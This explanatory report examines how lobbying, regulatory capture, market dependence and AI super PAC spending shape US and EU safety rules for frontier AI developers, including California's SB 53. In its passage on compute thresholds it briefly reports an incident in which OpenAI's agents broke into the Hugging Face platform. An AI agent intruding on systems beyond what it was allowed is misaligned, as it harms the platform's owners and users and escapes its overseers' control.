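# How corporate lobbying and market concerns shape government treatment of frontier AI developers

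## Frontier AI developers and the ways governments treat them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. Training means adjusting billions of numerical parameters until a model performs well. At the frontier, this requires data centres, specialised chips and research staff that very few companies can afford. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. A bill drafted by two members of the US Congress in June 2026 would have required twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, covering those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Only some lists of frontier developers include Meta. Chinese companies also train strong models, but Western debates mention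 them mostly as rivals that officials worry about.

"At or near the highest level" is too imprecise for a law, so laws usually set a threshold of computing power. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later rounds of training on the same model. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) puts heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

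Computing power is turning out to be a poor measure of capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, covers a disclosure made on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic may well remain a frontier developer under California law, since one model above that threshold is enough to qualify a company. But the main duties in the state's SB 53 apply only to models above the threshold. A developer must report a critical safety incident involving one of those models, and is "encouraged, but not required" to report one involving a smaller model. McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a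 platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 instead, which McCandlish thinks could cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors'.

So the plain definition by capability better identifies which companies matter, and the legal definitions matter where a particular duty depends on them.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 made its finances public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, put the money raised so far at $141 billion, of which $131 billion was unspent, and the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic and everyone it has promised to pay are counting on growth continuing for a long time.

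Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its financiers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts attached to the company's IPO filing. Google, a direct competitor, can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. Notes worth $42 billion, involving the chip designer Broadcom, cover rent on chips at 9 percent interest, which compounds instead of being due in cash. Public investors are joining these backers. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, and OpenAI should follow Anthropic to the market in 2027, according to the investment newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

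The small number of frontier developers changes the politics of regulating them. A frontier safety law applies to perhaps five companies, and the officials who write it know the chief executives by name, whereas a food safety law applies to thousands of businesses that ministers mostly don't know. Those few developers also hold much of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs," and officials who draft testing rules can't see inside them either. Because the companies own, supply and lend to one another, a rule that costs one of them money also affects shareholders of several others. But five companies are far easier to inspect than five thousand, and they sometimes want different things, as when Anthropic requested a stricter threshold.

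### What governments can do to them and for them

The treatment at issue here is binding safety rules, meaning legal duties or official standards meant to reduce severe harm from frontier models. California's SB 53 is a fairly light example. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The act does not let California stop a release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators have considered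 that stronger power.

Voluntary commitments can address the same issues without imposing a legal duty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models and works on standards, has tested models by agreement with their developers. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each developer set limits on how far its models advance, and cross each limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with matching data and some reservations about the measure. A company can abandon such commitments when a rival does. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a statement that it would not slow down alone. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers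 had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Binding rules have little effect if the authority never opens a case, however large the penalties. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

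Governments also deal with these companies in other roles. They buy from them, and can attach conditions to a contract or refuse to buy. They give out subsidies and control the land, power and water permits that every data centre needs. They use export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips or models abroad, which costs the sellers revenue but may protect domestic developers from foreign competition. They could also rescue a failing company with loans, guarantees or a purchase of shares. No law promises any AI developer a rescue, but investors may still expect one, a belief economists call an implicit guarantee.

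A government can be strict with AI developers in one of these ways and supportive in another. SB 53, for example, imposes reporting duties on the largest developers and also starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI research. Neither heavy spending on AI nor a contract dispute with a developer shows how strictly a state regulates safety.

### Who decides

In the United States, Congress can pass binding rules for the whole country, subject to the President's veto. The President also directs the federal agencies, including the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and administers most export controls, and the Defense Department, a large customer. In practice, the White House has set the direction. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reported that talk in Washington of regulating OpenAI and Anthropic was "largely drowned out by the White House's desire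 to see them succeed", while the states took the lead on safety. The Republican-led Congress of 2025 and 2026 mostly promoted AI development rather than restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with a long list of AI bills. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, pointed out that they will still face a president with a hands-off policy. He can veto their bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

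State legislatures can act without waiting for the federal government, and state attorneys general can sue, but they cannot overrule Congress. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace state law, an effect called preemption. For example, if a state required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and Congress then barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, developers would not have to meet the state's deadline during that time, even if Congress set no federal deadline to replace it.

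Congress could instead set a national minimum and leave states free to demand more, so preemption is a matter of degree. Proposals for preemption also tend to include federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft that would have ordered audits also contained a three-year preemption of state laws. The Senate proposal to block unsafe models would have overridden state AI laws too. Whether such a trade weakens safety rules depends on what the states lose and what the federal government would actually enforce. A president cannot make the trade alone, because an executive order directs federal agencies and displaces state law only where Congress has granted the authority. SB 53 takes a milder approach, under which California may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard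 is at least as strict as its own.

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to them. The same bodies must act again to amend or postpone a law already in force. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the Commission's own AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the Commission both enforces the rules for frontier developers and can propose loosening them.

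A UK government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually control which bills pass, so ministers in effect decide whether to legislate on frontier AI. Their main source of technical advice is the AI Security Institute, a unit of the science and technology department that tests frontier models. Ministers set it up without legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

### When a safety rule gives way

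The claim that governments have put the AI sector ahead of safety is too loose to check as it stands. It has two parts, one about what happened to a rule and one about why. On the first part, a safety rule gives way if officials do any of five things to it:

- withdraw it, by repealing a rule in force or dropping one they had formally proposed;
- narrow it, so that it covers fewer companies, fewer models or fewer duties;
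- make it voluntary, keeping the content and removing the obligation;
- delay it, by moving the date on which it takes effect;
- leave it unenforced, by not using their powers when a company appears to have broken it.

Proposals count, but less than laws in force. Legislatures drop most bills on most subjects, so the death of one AI bill is weak evidence of anything. Some changes fall outside the list. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, a threshold of 10^26 operations will miss some of those models even though no official has changed it. That is a failure to update the rule, and it starts to look like narrowing only when officials know about the gap and refuse to close it.

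The second part is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that a rule was weakened in order to protect the sector. While SB 53 was still a bill, its sponsors narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and instead had the state's technology department make annual recommendations to the legislature. It is not clear that the aim was to protect the sector, because the changes helped different companies. Dropping the audits spared the largest developers. Raising the threshold did nothing for Google or OpenAI, but it relieved mid-sized companies whose failure would do little harm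 to the state's economy.

The test of whether concern for the AI sector's prosperity caused a policy change is whether officials would have made the same change without that concern. Sometimes they would have, perhaps because they judged the risk to be smaller than the rule's supporters did, found the rule unworkable, or preferred one national standard to fifty state ones. Competition with China is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, since an official who wants American companies to beat Chinese ones will also protect the American companies. The two motives can be told apart only when a measure hurts both American companies and China, such as a ban on selling advanced chips there.

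Three influences could lead officials to protect the sector or leave them unable to regulate it independently. The companies' political activity, including lobbying, election spending and help with drafting rules, can steer regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry, which is called regulatory capture. Officials also depend on the investment, jobs and asset prices that the companies support, so concern for markets and growth can have a similar effect even without lobbying. Political scientists call this influence structural power. Finally, a state that lacks regulatory capacity (the staff, money, technical skill, access and legal authority to write and enforce rules) may be unable to regulate without the companies' help. If a rule fails only because the state lacks this capacity, its failure does not show that officials were protecting the industry.

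## What regulatory capture is and what would prove it

People who argue about AI policy often accuse one another of regulatory capture, but they can mean opposite things. Some mean that companies talked a government out of a safety rule, while others mean that the largest companies talked it into a rule only they can afford to follow. Economists and political scientists have studied both.

### Three definitions

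In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought a politically powerful industry would usually prefer rules to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a licensing rule keeps them out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that licensed airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

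Stigler looked for evidence in the content of rules. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. Together these accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But he included road quality because the public didn't want heavy trucks to damage the highways, so the limits may partly reflect the public interest. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. This is stronger evidence of capture, because it is hard to see how the distinction protected the roads.

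Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on it. His theory has trouble explaining where new regulation comes from. Industries have often opposed new rules, so they cannot have acquired all regulation, according to a 2021 article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes two definitions of regulatory capture from Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research. The broad one is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, and the narrow one is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. Neither fits frontier AI well. The broad definition would count almost all successful lobbying as capture, even lobbying that fixes a bad rule. Almost nothing in frontier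 AI meets the narrow definition, because several developers compete and the United States has no agency whose job is to regulate them.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that most claims of capture rest on good stories and little evidence. They set a more useful standard, under which regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show what the public interest required, that regulation moved away from it, and that the industry intended and caused the change.

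Some famous evidence fails this demanding standard. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised railroads. Olney expected the commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. A leaked strategy memo from an AI company would have the same weakness, since it could show what the company wanted but not whether it succeeded.

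The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means policy that serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose. This works for the enforcement of an existing law such as California's SB 53, but it doesn't help when the dispute is over whether to pass a law, as in many American disputes over frontier AI. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, which suits AI policy better than a yes or no. SB 53, for example, lost its independent audits in the legislature but kept its incident reports.

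### Weak rules, high barriers and ordinary persuasion

Capture that weakens rules should leave different evidence from capture that raises barriers to entry. A company that wants weaker rules opposes bills, asks for exemptions and tries to delay. An established company that wants to keep newcomers out asks for licences, audits and other requirements that impose fixed costs, and opposes exemptions for small firms. Older writing on capture concentrated on barriers to entry. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter wrote that the more extreme of those older diagnoses "no longer have compelling evidence behind them".

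Some kinds of influence are not capture. A company may persuade an official with a sound argument, for instance that a test required by a bill doesn't measure the danger the bill is about. Officials need this information, and often only the companies have it. It is also not capture when officials spare an industry unprompted because they fear for jobs and investment. This is structural power, which a later section covers.

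Capture is harder to identify when an official opposed regulation long before meeting anyone from an AI company. A former congressional staffer told researchers in 2024 that companies can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their view. Such support changes no one's mind, but it may determine which of these people gain influence. Proving capture in such a case would require showing that the official or adviser would not have had the job, platform or invitation without the industry's help.

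### What 17 policy experts reported

That staffer was speaking to Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the most direct study of capture in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were in the United States. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

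In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also published their own safety policies, which became the starting point for discussions of law. Experts named advocacy, from private meetings to salon dinners, in 13 interviews. Academia, where researchers depend on the industry for money and computing power, came up in ten, and information management, such as withholding details of how a company trained its model, came up in nine. The status of technology executives, whom politicians like to be close to, came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Experts said that donations were already important in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before AI companies and their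 investors began spending heavily on elections.

Most of these experts worried about rules that were too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost alone keeps newcomers out.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it was. Their counts record how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how much it affected policy. Experts may have noticed a campaign that failed and missed a phone call that stopped a bill. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, searches and referrals rather than random sampling, and contacted no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose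 models at the time. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have prompted some of their answers. The study did not follow any single decision from a company's request to an official's change of position, so it can't show whether any of this influence worked.

The interviews also show how hard it is to define the public interest. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts gave 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

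More recent work has broadened the evidence but has not established whether lobbying caused policy to change. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 instances of 27 patterns that they associate with capture. News reports are good evidence that companies tried to influence policy but weaker evidence that they succeeded, because journalists write about conspicuous lobbying whether or not it changes anything.

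### The argument for capture and its rivals

When someone says that AI companies captured a safety rule, the full argument runs as follows:

1. The stricter rule would have served the public better than what replaced it.
2. Officials moved away from the stricter rule and toward what the companies wanted.
3. Companies acted in order to bring this about.
4. Officials would not have moved without the companies' action.

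Two rival explanations give reasons to doubt that the stricter rule was better. One is uncertainty about risk. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the size that SB 53 describes, and methods for testing whether one could are still new. An official who thinks the danger is low, or that nobody can measure it yet, may sincerely prefer to wait.

The other claim is that the rule was bad policy even if the danger is real. Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather the knowledge they would need to regulate a fast-moving technology well. He compares AI with moderate drinking, on which health advice still shifts after a century of study. He would leave most problems to the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can adapt case by case. That seems reasonable for a defamatory chatbot. It is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because courts mostly act after the harm,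 and a company that has helped cause a disaster may not be able to pay for the damage.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) takes the risks seriously but argues that rules for models above a set threshold age badly because the frontier moves. A threshold that catches only the leaders today will catch small firms in a few years, and thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared missed some of the strongest of them. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models below California's threshold supports part of this argument. Ball would instead regulate companies through private bodies authorised by the government. Developers could opt in and receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. An official persuaded by this argument could vote against a threshold for reasons unrelated to Google's profits.

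Successive drafts of a bill are the best evidence that officials moved toward the companies' position. The sponsors of SB 53 narrowed it to meet objections, so there is little doubt that they moved in that direction. Showing that companies lobbied is usually easy too, because US law requires them to disclose part of their lobbying.

Most accusations of capture lack evidence for the causal claim. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), which Dickinson cites, gives three reasons to think AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions make a causal claim more plausible in advance, but they are equally present when a company lobbies and loses.

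Competition with China is the strongest alternative explanation to capture. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a widespread belief among policymakers that removing safety oversight will win the AI race, and considers it mistaken. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that any lead gained through deregulation would be short. Abiri also claims that the belief persists because it serves powerful interests, but that doesn't follow from its being mistaken. Officials have long feared rival powers' technology, and they can be wrong about China without any influence from lobbyists. However, the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies pressed the argument about competition with China on policymakers, so the fear of China can be both an alternative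 to capture and a means of it.

Prior ideology is easier to check, because people leave records. In 2024 Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that a regulator created to prevent catastrophes would come under political pressure to police ordinary uses of AI as well. Ball joined the White House science office the following year. When an official's published views predate both the job and the lobbying, the companies probably didn't shape those views, though they may have welcomed the appointment.

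### A costly rule that costs rivals more

Suppose a large developer supports a safety rule that costs every company $5 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in about 40 minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance. Is the large developer's support an attempt at regulatory capture?

A heavier burden on small firms doesn't prove regulatory capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules which improve safety on balance can still favour large firms. Established companies can more easily prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis led many small banks to exit. Some economists have inferred a motive from such effects. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found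 that US workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and called this predation. Carpenter and Moss object that a statistical association of this kind can't support such a strong conclusion.

Better evidence would come from the details that the company fights over. It looks like an attempt to raise barriers if the company insists on an expensive rule when a cheaper one would protect the public equally well, or if it opposes an exemption for small firms. SB 53 has such an exemption, because its heavier duties apply only above a revenue threshold. This is fairly good evidence against the theory that large developers used the law to shut out start-ups, but Stigler would not have found it conclusive. He noticed that small firms often benefit from regulation that an industry has acquired, because they have votes and sympathy. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959,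 the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent.

The exemption also doesn't protect competitors of similar size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. For a frontier developer, this is a more plausible commercial motive than fear of start-ups. Such a law may still benefit the public if the company's practices are worth copying. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made a related point during the 2023 debates, when smaller challengers were also asking for government intervention.

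### The charge that safety advocacy is a capture strategy

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

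Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

Sacks's charge has a precedent in the respected theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists campaign for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers quietly support it because it brings them customers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Sacks's version is unusual because it puts Anthropic in both roles.

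The accusation is weak by Carpenter and Moss's definition. It assumes that the state laws are contrary to the public interest, which is the point in dispute. Its causal claim is also implausible. Dickinson cites a count of about 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025, on subjects well beyond frontier safety, and one company can hardly have been behind most of them. Large parts of the technology industry had also fought SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier bill, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. "Capture by the industry" is a poor description of one company winning a law that most of its industry opposes.

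Amodei's reply is more convincing about start-ups than about motive. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, so it gains if customers and governments care more about safety, but its stated fears could still be sincere. Its later request for a lower computing threshold is better evidence of sincerity than anything in the reply, because a lower threshold could burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

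Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes industry figures who allege capture to defeat regulation, and Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusers. Such motives are a reason to check an accusation carefully, but they don't make it false.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make nearly the opposite charge, that companies use safety techniques to prevent or delay binding rules. Their main example is evaluations, the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, yet describe the science of testing as too young to legislate on. Amodei wrote in 2024, about SB 1047, that the science's "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,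 too early", and OpenAI had used similar language the year before. Research money then goes into improving the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and delays legislation again.

Yew and Judge make a good case that safety work can have this effect, and they accept that the techniques may also protect people. They don't show that legislators would have acted sooner without that work. The science of evaluation was young in 2024, and an honest adviser with no shares in any AI company could have given the same advice. A company would expose the argument as a tactic if it kept repeating it as the tests improved. Anthropic supported SB 53, a lighter bill, in 2025.

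Sacks's account and Yew and Judge's account can't both be right about the same act. Anthropic would ask for binding rules if it wanted to burden its rivals, and for voluntary ones if it wanted to escape regulation. A company could do each at different times, so testing the charge means checking what the company asked for on each bill, in private as well as in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

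### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Officials rarely record their motives, so most of the useful evidence concerns timing, wording and the choices they make when two explanations predict different decisions.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies captured the rule and weakened it | Officials change position soon after private lobbying, adopt the companies' wording, and give no reason that independent experts accept | Officials held the same position before the lobbying, or weakened the rule in ways the companies did not want |
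| Large companies captured the rule to keep rivals out | They ask for high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small firms | They accept exemptions, or ask for duties that fall mainly on themselves |
| Officials feared losing to China | They also restrict chip sales to China at American companies' expense, and keep rules that don't slow development | They relax rules that have no bearing on the race, or allow sales that help China |
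| Officials already opposed regulation | Their earlier speeches and votes match, and they treat other industries the same way | They regulate other industries strictly and make an exception for AI |
| Officials were unsure about the risk | They pay for testing, require disclosure, and tighten rules when evidence of danger grows | They cut testing budgets or ignore new evidence |
| Officials thought the rule was badly designed | They propose another way to reach the same goal | They drop the goal along with the rule |

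More than one row can apply to the same decision. A senator may have feared China for years and still have taken the wording of an exemption from a lobbyist. In that case, lobbying probably explains the exemption better than it explains the senator's vote on the whole bill, so it makes sense to test for capture one provision at a time.

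## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies try to influence American officials in two ways that leave public records. They lobby, which means approaching officials directly about a decision, and they or their owners pay for campaigns for or against candidates. The records show fairly well who paid and how much, but it is much harder to find out what they got in return.

### What lobbying disclosures record and omit

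The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires a company with its own lobbyists to file a quarterly report with Congress. In it, the company estimates its total spending on federal lobbying, names its lobbyists, and lists the issues they worked on and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Anthropic's lobbyists, for instance, worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026 and met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

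A company doesn't have to name the officials it lobbied in its federal reports or disclose what it asked them for. An entry such as "AI safety standards" could refer to a request for stricter standards or for none. The company also doesn't have to break down its spending by issue, so an outsider can't tell how much of Meta's total went to AI and how much to children's online safety. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive can meet a dozen senators without appearing in the report. The federal reports also omit most lobbying of state governments, which have led on AI safety.

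Some paid advice does not appear in lobbying disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, a defence AI company that works with a large lobbying firm on its messaging. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so no filing shows the fees.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Frontier developers hardly lobbied until recently. In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later both had passed $1 million a quarter, though Meta and Google still spent far more. These are the totals that Axios took from the filings for the first half of 2026:

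| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. By the second quarter, it was also outspending the chip designer Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. Meta was still the biggest technology lobbyist in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

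*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Anthropic and OpenAI together reported about $3.2 million and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the total was at most $5.2 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside firms differently. Its growth rates are useful, but its totals aren't comparable with those in the table.

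These sums do not measure spending against safety rules. Much of Anthropic's lobbying was probably self-defence. Its first-quarter filing covered its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Anthropic has also asked for some stricter rules.

Totals for all AI-related lobbying are much larger, but they don't measure spending by AI companies alone. Bloomberg Government estimated that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That estimate excludes what companies report for their own lobbyists, but it includes the full fee from any filing that mentions AI among other issues, with search terms ranging from "large language model" to "internet of things". Many of the clients wanted protection from AI companies, including the Recording Industry Association of America,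 which lobbies for copyright holders and paid more than $1 million. Such totals also include defence contractors because, as Truthout noted, a shipbuilder that lobbies for unmanned vessels now cites AI. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) later put AI-related revenue at over $53 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone, up 36 percent in a year. That growth rate implies that revenue was higher in early 2025 than in the late-2025 quarter Bloomberg Government had reported as a record, so the method must have changed.

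The advocacy group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all registered federal lobbyists, reported working on AI in 2025 (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or their trade groups. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists at six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

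### How super PACs work

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court then held that the government may not limit contributions to groups that only spend independently.

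A donor can give any amount to a super PAC, which buys television and online advertisements and leaflets for or against a candidate. The super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. But a nonprofit can give to a super PAC, or run one, without naming its own donors. Critics call money from these undisclosed donors "dark money".

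An AI-funded political committee's advertisements may not make its donors or its interest in AI obvious. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". A committee in an AI-funded network spent about $372,000 on the advertisement, which never mentioned AI. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, and that most didn't discuss AI.

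The AI committees copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, built up a very large fund before the 2024 elections and used it to attack the industry's critics and help its allies in both parties. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who favoured strict rules for crypto, lost his seat that year, and Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat.

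### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Two networks account for most of the AI money in congressional races. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, and they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. Other donors to Leading the Future include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*).

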